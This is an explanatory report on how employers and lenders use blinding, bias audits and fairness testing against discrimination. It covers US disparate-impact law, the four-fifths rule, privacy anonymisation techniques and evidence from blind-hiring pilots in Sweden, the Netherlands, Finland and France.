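# Anonymisation, bias audits and fairness testing: how organisations try to reduce discrimination and what the evidence shows

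## Discrimination, bias and the three practices compared

Employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies decide who gets an interview, a mortgage, a flat or a benefit, and many now use software to score or rank applicants first. Anti-discrimination law limits the grounds on which they may decide. Organisations that want to comply, or simply want fairer results, rely mostly on three practices. They hide identifying details from decision-makers (anonymisation), have someone compare outcomes between groups (bias audits), or test the decision procedure and change it where it puts a group at a disadvantage (fairness testing). All three are loosely described as reducing bias, which here means a systematic tilt against a group, whether or not it is unlawful. Most of the evidence on these practices comes from hiring and lending.

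### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list depends on the statute. For US employment, the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued by the Justice Department and other federal agencies, gives race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. Lending is covered by other statutes with somewhat different lists, chiefly the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Private employers in the US are mostly free to make arbitrary decisions on other grounds.

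Deleting a protected characteristic from a file leaves in other information that correlates with it. A postcode can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated, and the year someone left school indicates their approximate age. Permitted information that stands in for a protected characteristic is called a proxy. A software model that learns from past decisions can pick up these correlations even if nobody looked for them or wanted them.

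A variable can be a stronger or weaker proxy for a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders guard against discrimination. One regulator described lenders sorting candidate variables into green, yellow and red lists. Lenders use green variables freely because they have a clear and defensible connection to credit, analyse yellow ones further, and keep red ones out of their models. Variables that predict repayment but also correlate with race or sex are difficult to classify, and no definition of a proxy settles how to treat them.

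### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a manager throws out applications from women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. European law has rough counterparts in direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

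Disparate impact goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither had much to do with how well people did the job. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, so the diploma rule alone would have qualified Black men at about a third of the white rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, to cover practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could defend such a practice by showing business necessity, meaning that it was related to job performance. The Court also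 said that Congress had not meant to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department lawyers who advise the US government, opposes the doctrine but follows the statute in describing how a claim works. The complainant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

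The words "particular employment practice" affect which figures to compare. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs had gone mostly to non-white workers and the better jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough and that the workers had to isolate the practice responsible. An overall headcount is therefore weak legal evidence, and it is more useful to compare the people who reached a given step with those who got past it.

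Efforts to avoid one kind of discrimination can lead to the other. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than the rest, and it threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost the suit. The law therefore limits how an employer can correct a disparity. Giving members of the disadvantaged group extra interviews because of their group carries the clearest legal risk. Replacing a badly justified criterion for every applicant looks much safer, though the Office of Legal Counsel argued in its opinion that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That opinion is part of the US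 government's wider retreat from disparate impact, but private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

This hypothetical example illustrates the measures. An employer advertises a job and gets 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. It interviews 180 people from group A and 80 from group B.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the employer selects:

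- Group A: 180 / 600 = 30%
- Group B: 80 / 400 = 20%

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. For group B that is 20 / 30, or 0.67. (Group A, as the most-selected group, has a ratio of 1 by definition.)

Four US agencies set a threshold for this number in 1978, when they jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, the enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). At the invented employer, group A's rate is 30%, so group B would need a rate of 24%, or 96 interviews, to meet the threshold, but it got 80.

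Meeting or missing the four-fifths mark does not prove whether discrimination occurred. In the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, the agencies described the figure as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. The Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, and enforcement agencies use the figure to decide which cases to look at more closely.

Part of the reason is statistical. If the employer had picked its 260 interviewees with no regard to group, a gap of at least ten percentage points would have appeared in fewer than one in a thousand rounds, so chance is a poor explanation for the ratio of 0.67. In a firm a tenth of the size, with 18 interviews for 60 applicants from group A and 8 for 40 from group B, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide in roughly one round in three. A large firm can have the opposite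 problem. If it interviews 30% of 6,000 applicants from group A and 25% of 4,000 from group B, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, even though chance would almost never produce such a gap among so many people. The Guidelines allow for both situations by telling agencies to consider statistical significance and small numbers alongside the ratio.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. With the same ten-percentage-point gap, selection rates of 30% and 20% give a ratio of 0.67, while rates of 90% and 80% give 0.89.

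The ratio also doesn't show what caused the disparity. The invented employer's 0.67 could come from a recruiter who dislikes group B, which is disparate treatment, or from a criterion that is unrelated to the job and that group B meets less often, as with Duke Power's diploma, which is disparate impact. It could also come from a criterion that does predict good work, or from an advertisement that drew many unqualified applicants from one group, and both of these may be lawful. Under the Guidelines, a poor ratio triggers a demand for validation, which is evidence that the selection procedure measures something the job needs. In the three-step claim, the ratio is relevant only to the first step.

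The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In July 2026 the EEOC published plans to rescind its version of the Guidelines. It projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal then went to the White House for review. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commissioners voted 2–1 for rescission on 8 December 2026. TrustList is a minor HR news site and the only source for the vote, but the date is within a few weeks of the agency's November target.

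The vote's practical effect is smaller than it sounds. It leaves disparate-impact liability in place, because that liability is in the statute. It also leaves in place other agencies' copies of the Guidelines, such as the Labor Department's, which was still in the federal code in June 2026. Employers do lose an agreed method of defending a selection procedure, though according to the National Law Review article, it is unclear whether courts will keep using it. Use of the impact ratio does not depend on federal approval. For example, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to have it calculated.

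### Hiding, measuring and changing

Each of the three practices does something different to the invented employer's 1,000 applications, and what it achieves depends on where the 0.67 came from. Two causes are enough to show this. In one version, a recruiter reads the applications and marks people down on seeing that they belong to group B. In the other, no one reacts to group at all, but a scoring model subtracts points for gaps in employment, and group B's members have more gaps. (Group B might be women, who more often take time out to look after children.)

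Blinding withholds names, group membership and similar details from the person or model that decides. Many organisations call this anonymisation, though that word also refers to a privacy technique with a different aim. Blinding addresses the cause in the recruiter's case, because the recruiter cannot mark applicants down for details that are withheld. If that was the whole cause, the ratio could rise to about 1. Blinding changes nothing in the scoring model's case, because the model never used the group label and the gaps remain visible, so the same 80 people from group B get interviews.

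A bias audit is a documented examination of a system's outcomes by group, usually by someone other than the system's developer. The auditor calculates the 0.67 figure and reports it, whatever its cause. The audit itself does not change the number of interviews, which stays at 80. The report may well prompt a manager or an applicant's lawyer to act, but any improvement then comes from what they do. A firm could meet every duty to audit while publishing the same 0.67 every year.

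Fairness testing measures how a procedure behaves across groups or on altered inputs. The tester can submit the same application twice with only the name changed. If the scores differ, the decision depends on the name, and the problem lies with the recruiter. The tester can also drop each criterion in turn and recalculate the ratio, which would reveal the penalty for gaps in the other version of the example. The next step is correction, in which the firm changes the data, the model, the threshold or the target to reduce the disparity. Suppose the firm stops subtracting points for gaps and again interviews 260 people, now 168 from group A (28%) and 92 from group B (23%). The ratio rises to 0.82.

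| Practice | What the firm does | Ratio if a recruiter marks down group B | Ratio if the model penalises gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Hides the group label | Rises, perhaps to 1 | Stays at 0.67 |
| Bias audit | Measures and reports | Stays at 0.67 | Stays at 0.67 |
| Testing with correction | Finds the cause and changes the procedure | Rises, if the firm restrains or blinds the recruiter | Rises, to 0.82 in the example |

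Blinding controls the information that goes into a decision rule, and an audit describes the results. Neither alters a rule that the firm already knows to be biased. Changing the rule is a separate step, and a firm can take any of the three steps without the others.

Correction is not simply the best of the three practices. A firm can adopt blinding without knowing whether its recruiters are prejudiced, and blinding may prevent discrimination that no one would have detected. Correction needs data on who belongs to which group, enough applicants to distinguish a pattern from chance, and some confidence about the law after *Ricci*. If people without gaps did turn out to be better at the job, dropping the penalty would also make selection less accurate, and the firm would have to decide whether the new rule still served its purpose about as well. Firms often learn from an audit that there is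 something to correct.

Firms can also combine the practices, within limits. A firm can keep applicants' group labels in a separate file, hidden from the recruiter but available to the auditor. If it anonymises applications by never collecting the labels, it cannot calculate its own ratio between groups, such as 0.67.

Which of the three practices reduces discrimination in real organisations depends on what causes the disparities there, and only experiments and records can establish that. Why organisations choose the practices they do is also unclear, given that the practice that changes the rule also requires the most of them. Some critics argue that the law is partly responsible, because a legally required audit uses up the money and attention that a search for causes would have needed.

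## Anonymisation: protecting privacy and hiding group membership

An employer that says it anonymises job applications usually means that it hides names from the recruiter. This is blinding, done in the hope of fairer decisions. Privacy anonymisation, which a hospital might use on patient records, alters a dataset so that no one can link its records to individuals. Both practices start by deleting names, which is probably why they share a word.

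People who build software often use "anonymisation" in its privacy sense. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe, who reported that most privacy measures saw little real-world use and that anonymisation was one of the few exceptions. A firm may therefore hold "anonymised" data that nobody there has checked for discrimination.

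### What privacy anonymisation guarantees

Deleting names does not make records anonymous. The agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees once gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members, and sold a copy to industry, because it believed the data were anonymous. The records still contained ZIP codes, birth dates and sex. In *k-anonymity*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2002) described buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars and matching it to the records on those three details. Governor William Weld lived there. Six Cambridge voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so his medical records could be identified. Sweeney had earlier estimated that the same three details were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population.

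Her remedy starts from the quasi-identifier, meaning the set of attributes that an outsider could match against other data. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values that occurs in it occurs in at least k rows. The data holder gets there by making values coarser (a birth year in place of a date, a ZIP code without its last digit) and by deleting values or rows that still stand out. These are seven rows of Sweeney's own example, where k is 2 and the quasi-identifier consists of the first four columns:

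| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Medical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | short breath |
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | chest pain |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | obesity |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | short breath |

Here, k-anonymity guarantees only that someone who knows a neighbour's race, birth year, sex and ZIP code will find at least two matching rows and cannot tell which is the neighbour's. But both of the Black women born in 1965 have hypertension, so a neighbour who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. In *ℓ-diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues pointed out this weakness and proposed a stricter standard, also called ℓ-diversity, which requires every set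 of matching rows to contain at least ℓ well-represented values of the sensitive attribute. The two women's rows fail for any ℓ above 1. A further refinement, t-closeness, requires the mix of sensitive values in each set to stay within a distance t of the mix in the whole table, so that knowing which set someone is in reveals little about them.

These standards all rely on the data holder guessing correctly which attributes an outsider could match. Differential privacy avoids the guess by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the result of a calculation. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, give the usual definition. A randomised calculation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

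Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose the invented employer with 1,000 applicants wants to publish how many of them have a gap in their employment history, and the true number is 360. One person's presence can change that count by at most 1, so the employer adds random noise scaled to that change. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the standard method gives a figure within 5 of the truth about nine times in ten. Any given figure is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if a particular applicant is in the data as if she isn't, whatever else the observer knows about her. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, so the protection is much weaker. An error of 5 matters little for a count of 360 but makes a count of 4 useless.

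In pseudonymisation, the least ambitious approach, the data holder replaces names with codes and keeps a separate key that connects the two. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* that this makes it harder to link data to a person but does not aim to cut the link completely. European privacy law therefore still applies to whoever holds the key.

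Whether data protection law applies to an organisation that receives coded data depends on whether it could identify the people in the data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted in July for public consultation, the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. If a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute that has no realistic way of identifying the patients, the records are anonymous for the institute but not for the hospital. They would still be personal data for a contractor working on the hospital's instructions, because the law judges the contractor's position from the hospital's perspective. The same reasoning would apply to a software vendor that scores coded job applications for an employer.

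*New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the guidelines' three criteria for testing a dataset. No combination of attributes should single out one individual, no one should be able to link the data to another dataset about the same person, and no one should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about that person. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, and failing any of them calls for further analysis. Sweeney's table does well on the first criterion, but its hypertension rows show why the third is needed.

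### Privacy without blinding, and blinding without privacy

Sweeney's table gives patients some protection from being identified, but it lists the race and sex of every one of them. An employer could similarly coarsen the dates and postcodes in ten years of hiring records until the table was k-anonymous, while leaving the group label in every row. If the employer then gave the table to a developer, the developer's model could use the label directly. None of the privacy guarantees requires removing group membership, so long as enough people share each combination of values.

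A CV can just as easily hide an applicant's group while leaving the applicant identifiable. It might omit the name, photograph and date of birth but still list five years at a small firm and the title of a dissertation. A recruiter may not know the applicant's group, but could identify the applicant with a short web search.

Blinded applications are almost always pseudonymised rather than anonymised, because somebody at the firm has to know whom to invite. An organisation cannot make a decision about a particular person using data that nobody can link to that person. Privacy anonymisation is therefore useful for datasets that firms publish, share or use to train models, while blinding is useful when they make decisions about individuals. Coarser postcodes can serve both purposes, because they make people harder to find and are weaker proxies for race. A firm that coarsens its data for privacy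 may also make race somewhat harder to infer, but it has no reason to expect this.

### How a disparity survives blinding

Suppose the invented employer's scoring model penalises career gaps, so that the firm interviews 35% of applicants without a gap and 10% of applicants with one, regardless of group. Gaps occur in 20% of group A and 60% of group B.

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: interviews | Group B: applicants | Group B: interviews |
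|---|---|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 480 | 168 | 160 | 56 |
| Career gap | 120 | 12 | 240 | 24 |
| Total | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Two applicants with the same employment history have the same chance, whichever group they belong to. The selection rates are still 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio 0.67, because group B has more people in the row where chances are poor. Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for leaving protected characteristics out of a model. This ensures that the model does not use the label itself, but it does not guarantee equal selection rates.

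A penalty like this can also arise without anyone choosing it. Imagine that the firm's past recruiters ignored career gaps but disliked group B, so they interviewed 30% of group A and 20% of group B, with or without gaps. The firm deletes the group label from its records and trains a model to predict who got an interview. Of the 640 people without gaps, the recruiters had interviewed 144 from group A and 32 from group B, or 27.5%. Of the 360 people with gaps, they had interviewed 36 from group A and 48 from group B, or 23.3%. The model therefore gives applicants with gaps a chance of an interview about four percentage points lower. The difference comes from the recruiters' dislike of group B, because gaps are more common in that group and so act as a proxy for it.

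How much harm follows depends on how the firm uses the predictions. If it interviews people at the predicted rates, group A ends up with 26.7% and group B with 25%, a ratio of 0.94. Blinding has then removed most of the prejudice, because a career gap is only a rough sign of group membership. But firms more often rank applicants and take the top of the list. All 260 interviews would then go to people without gaps, about 195 of them from group A and 65 from group B. The rates would be 32.5% and 16.3%, and the ratio 0.5, which is worse than the prejudiced recruiters managed. (A real model would have many other criteria to rank people by, which would dilute the effect of this one. They might also include more proxies, and a model with enough of them can work out group membership almost as well as if it had the label.)

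### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon ran into this problem with software it began building in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on accounts from five people familiar with the work. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges.

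Amazon changed the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but according to Dastin's sources, the models could still have found other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Few developers would recognise "executed" as a proxy for sex, even if they thought to remove "women's".

The case illustrates the mechanism well but is weaker evidence of how much harm such models do. Dastin's sources were anonymous, and Amazon published no selection rates. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The project also ended because the models often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

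### When hiding the label helps

Blinding is most likely to work when the decision-maker would otherwise treat people differently because of their group, and when the rest of the file reveals little about who belongs to which group. A recruiter who dislikes group B and sees only answers to a work-related test is close to the ideal case. With a full CV, the same recruiter can guess an applicant's group from a school, a club or a first language, and may still discriminate, though with less certainty. Field experiments can test how often real recruiters' files come close to the ideal.

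Models differ from recruiters because they can combine hundreds of weak clues to group membership that no human reader would notice. They also have no dislike of any group. A model uses group membership only if it helps to predict the target its developer chose, so whether hiding it is wise depends heavily on that target.

### The argument for showing a model the label

Economists and computer scientists have argued that hiding group membership from a model can make its decisions less accurate and less fair. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not how they make it. Using college admissions data, they showed that including race could improve equity and efficiency.

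The same fact can mean different things in different groups. Suppose that 240 applicants from group B and 120 from group A have career gaps. Most of the gaps in group B come from looking after children and reveal little about a person's work, while gaps in group A more often follow a dismissal. Of these applicants, 55% of group B and 25% of group A would do the job well. A model that doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to can only give all 360 the average, 45%. It underrates the group B applicants by ten percentage points and overrates those from group A by twenty. The firm therefore passes over good candidates from group B, which is already behind, and interviews weaker ones from group A. If the model knew each applicant's group, it would correct both errors.

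This argument depends on a sound target. If the model predicts job performance, and the firm measures performance fairly, extra information can only improve the prediction. If the model predicts the decisions of past recruiters who disliked group B, the label lets it reproduce their 30% and 20% figures exactly. Hiding the label does not fix a bad target either, as researchers found with a health-care algorithm that excluded race but used spending as a stand-in for illness.

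Rambachan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan later considered the possibility that the people who build the algorithm are themselves prejudiced. They proposed requiring firms to disclose their algorithms but otherwise leaving the training unrestricted. In their model, algorithms under such disclosure always produce less discrimination than human decision-makers do. This theoretical result relies on a regulator that receives the disclosures and can interpret them.

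US law mostly restricts this approach. If a model takes race as an input and scores two otherwise identical applicants differently, that looks like disparate treatment. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it also barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For hiring tests, this rules out the group-specific thresholds that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend as the proper way to address equity. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which greatly narrowed what colleges can do in admissions, the setting of the Kleinberg example.

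There is also a moral case for blinding. When the model is given the group label, its estimate for an applicant from group A with a career gap drops from 45% to 25% because of how other members of group A have performed. He may have taken time off to look after a parent, and he can do nothing about his group's average. Many people think it wrong to judge him that way, even if it makes the predictions more accurate overall. The blind model also scores him by an average, that of everyone with a gap, so the objection must be that some categories, because of their history, should not count against anyone.

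Medicine has a similar dispute. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues note in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* that considering race and ethnicity can make predictions of disease risk more accurate, while critics worry that it encourages a racialised view of medicine. The objection is stronger in hiring, because an employer who scores a group lower reduces its members' chances of a job, whereas a doctor who screens more people from a high-risk group is offering them a service.

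### What anonymised training data do to a model's fairness

Experiments suggest that privacy anonymisation can affect discrimination even though it leaves group labels unchanged. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, applied k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness to three standard datasets, two on income and one on criminal risk scores. They trained models on the original and the anonymised versions, repeated each experiment 40 times, and compared the results by sex and by race.

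Differences between groups generally grew as anonymisation became stricter. On one of the income datasets, the gap between men's and women's selection rates was 0.38 for the model trained on the original data and almost 0.68 at k = 100. Arcolezi and colleagues also found that the gap between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of people deserving a favourable prediction who got one) rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. These were the largest increases, and for race in the same dataset the gaps grew only slightly, and only at some values of k. On the other two datasets, at least two of the three group measures got worse for every characteristic the researchers examined. The effect persisted when they used more of the data or other types of model.

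Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the damage to coarse values and deleted rows, which distort the relationship between group, other attributes and outcome. A model may lose the detail that distinguishes one woman's career from another's and rely on broad categories instead. Their set-up was deliberately severe, since they treated every attribute except the outcome as part of the quasi-identifier and allowed the software to delete up to a fifth of the records. An employer that coarsened only birth dates and postcodes would probably do less harm. Arcolezi and colleagues recommend moderate settings, such as k = 10.

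Individual fairness is the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. On two of the study's three measures of it, the models mostly did better after anonymisation, but this is largely an artefact. Once the software has replaced exact ages with wide bands and made occupations less specific, many applicants have identical records, so the model gives them identical predictions. These count as perfectly consistent, even if the applicants differ in ways that matter for the decision. Arcolezi and colleagues warn that a firm could use such scores to make a model look fairer than it is.

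Differential privacy has a related problem, which researchers have studied for longer. The usual way to train a neural network privately works in small steps. At each step the software calculates how every record would change the model, caps the size of each record's influence, and adds random noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Records from under-represented groups tend to call for larger changes, so the cap cuts away more of what they would have contributed. The noise does more damage too where there are few records to average it out. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically, tracing unequal losses to the cap, to a group's share of the data, and to differences in how strongly its features show up. (Researchers in this field call any such unequal loss "disparate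 impact", which is not the legal meaning.)

Later results are more mixed. In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the unequal effect arises mainly because developers reuse settings they had tuned for ordinary training. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six. It widened the accuracy gap between groups on four, though the groups in one of those were handwritten digits, not people. The gap in selection rates, which is closer to what an employer's impact ratio measures, widened on two of the five datasets where it applied. Tuning the settings for private training narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets but removed the added disparity on only one of them. Tuning also uses the data again, which leaks a little more private information.

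Combining privacy protection with bias correction can leave a small group with both a less useful model and weaker privacy. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that, in data on criminal risk, one under-represented racial subgroup lost up to 49% of the model's usefulness and had the least reliable privacy protection. The subgroup kept good protection under only one of the five correction methods at ε = 3, and under none at ε = 5.

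There are partial remedies. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes a different way of capping each record's influence, which significantly improved accuracy for the worst-served class. Another is to train on synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble real ones. In the experiments in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), modelling each group separately generally made the synthetic data serve the groups more equally. Under strict differential privacy, though, this produced poorer data, and it disadvantaged the minority when the groups differed in size.

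## Evidence on hiding identity from recruiters and models

The name on a job application affects who gets an interview. Researchers measure this with correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the name or some other sign of group membership. *Changing resumes to reduce hiring discrimination* (2019), a review by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports discrimination in 27 of 31 comparisons across thirteen countries. In one of these studies, from the US in 2004, applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more interview invitations than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names.

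Correspondence studies use fictitious applicants, so they can only measure who gets invited to interview. They also can't show what an employer would do if names were hidden, since recruiters might find other reasons to turn down the same people. To test that, researchers need employers who fill real jobs without seeing who has applied. Several European city governments have tried this, as have firms in France and Germany.

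### City governments that hid names

Gothenburg, in Sweden, tried blinding job applications between 2004 and 2006 because it wanted to hire more immigrants. In two city districts, applicants filled in a form that left out their name, sex and origin, and managers chose whom to interview from the form alone. A third district recruited as usual. Åslund and Nordström Skans (*Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, 2007) compared outcomes for 3,529 applicants to 109 jobs. In the third district, applicants of non-Western origin were about nine percentage points less likely to get an interview than Swedes with similar qualifications, and women were six points less likely than similar men. In the blinded districts, neither gap was distinguishable from zero. They put the gain from blinding at about eight points for each group.

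The pattern was different for job offers. Women's chances of an offer rose by six or seven percentage points, but those of non-Western applicants did not rise, perhaps because managers learned who they were at the interview. The data contain only 167 offers, so a moderate gain for non-Western applicants could have gone undetected. The gain for women looks implausibly large, given that only 5% of all applicants got an offer.

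The districts also differed in ways other than blinding. The two blinded districts had asked to take part, and the unblinded district drew twice as many applicants per job. Its personnel office was sceptical of blinding, which it saw as an obstacle to its work on ethnic diversity. Managers there still interviewed fewer non-Western applicants than the applicants' qualifications would predict.

In the Dutch city of Nijmegen, officials assigned the seven departments of the city administration to two groups in 2006, so neither the departments nor their recruiters chose whether to take part. For one group, staff whited out each applicant's name, email address, birthplace and nationality. Bøg and Kranendonk (2011), in *Labor Market Discrimination of Minorities?*, analysed the 1,200 applications that arrived over six months. These are the raw interview rates:

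| | Majority applicants | Applicants with non-Western names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names visible | 15.7% | 8.7% | 0.55 |
| Names hidden | 9.6% | 8.8% | 0.92 |

The ratio improved because majority applicants did worse, while minority applicants did no better. This is partly because the blinded vacancies drew more applicants (39 on average, against 28), which lowered everyone's chances. Minority applicants may therefore have done better than they would have in an equally large pool without blinding. The evidence that blinding narrowed the gap between the two groups is also weaker than the table suggests. The gap was statistically significant in the ordinary departments and not in the blinded ones, but the difference between the two gaps was marginally significant at best.

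Bøg and Kranendonk found no significant gap in job offers between minority and majority applicants, whether or not recruiters saw names, and therefore no effect of blinding on offers. However, only four minority applicants got an offer in the ordinary departments and three in the blinded ones, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect.

The city repeated the experiment in 2007 with the two groups of departments swapped. This time the departments that could see names showed no overall gap in interviews, although a gap remained for jobs that required more education. Bøg and Kranendonk suspect that recruiters had adapted. Many disliked blinding, and they now knew that the city would judge them by comparing the two groups' invitation rates. Chance is another possibility, which the city had raised after the first round.

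The most encouraging results come from Helsinki, which blinded applications for 13 job titles, including youth workers and administrative assistants, for most of 2020. The city's HR department gave managers a summary of each application that left out the name, address, age, language skills and place of study, and listed the length of past jobs without dates. Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023), in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, compared these job titles with the city's other vacancies, before and during the pilot. Overall, 8% of applicants with Finnish-sounding names and 4% of those with foreign-sounding names got an interview. Blinding raised the chances of applicants with foreign-sounding names by about five percentage points relative to those with Finnish-sounding names, enough to close the gap.

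The gain also persisted through to hiring, even though managers saw the full applications before the interviews. Women's chances of being interviewed or hired did not change measurably. Kanninen and colleagues also checked whether managers made worse choices when they knew less about applicants. New employees in the pilot jobs stayed about as long and earned about as much as other new employees, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

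The hiring result calls for some caution. The estimated effect is more than five percentage points, although only about one applicant in 45 was hired. Hiring records were also missing more often for the pilot vacancies. The data confirm blinding for only 44 of the 99 vacancies, partly because HR staff had to remove identifying details by hand. Kanninen and colleagues counted all 99 as blinded, which would normally make an effect look smaller.

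Vacancies that the city advertised as anonymous also attracted more applicants, and the share who were women rose by about six percentage points. The share with foreign-sounding names fell by about three points, though that could be due to chance. Kanninen and colleagues suggest that the announcement may have made some people think the workplace had few foreign employees.

### Employers that already favoured minority applicants

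France passed a law requiring anonymous job applications in 2006 but never enforced it. In 2009 the government launched a trial through Pôle Emploi, the public employment service. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, 1,005 firms took part, 62% of those invited. For each vacancy, Pôle Emploi selected a pool of suitable applicants. Researchers decided at random whether the firm received ordinary CVs or CVs without names, addresses, photographs, sex, age, nationality and family details. This is a stronger test than any of the city pilots because the assignment was random.

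In the study described in J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, minority candidates were people who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below other candidates' when CVs were ordinary and 13 points below when CVs were anonymous. The hiring gap also widened, by 3.7 points. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that minority candidates' chances of an interview fell from one in ten to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six. On those figures, the impact ratio fell from 0.8 to about 0.27.

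*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Resumes* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) proposes two reasons. One is that the firms had volunteered, and with ordinary CVs they were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that had declined, so anonymising CVs mostly stopped well-disposed employers from acting on their preferences.

The other explanation is that anonymity removed context. With names and addresses visible, the participating firms gave less weight to interrupted work histories and similar weaknesses in minority candidates. A recruiter might well judge two years of unemployment less harshly if the applicant lived somewhere with few jobs. Without the address, the gap counted fully against the applicant. This resembles the argument for giving a model each applicant's group label.

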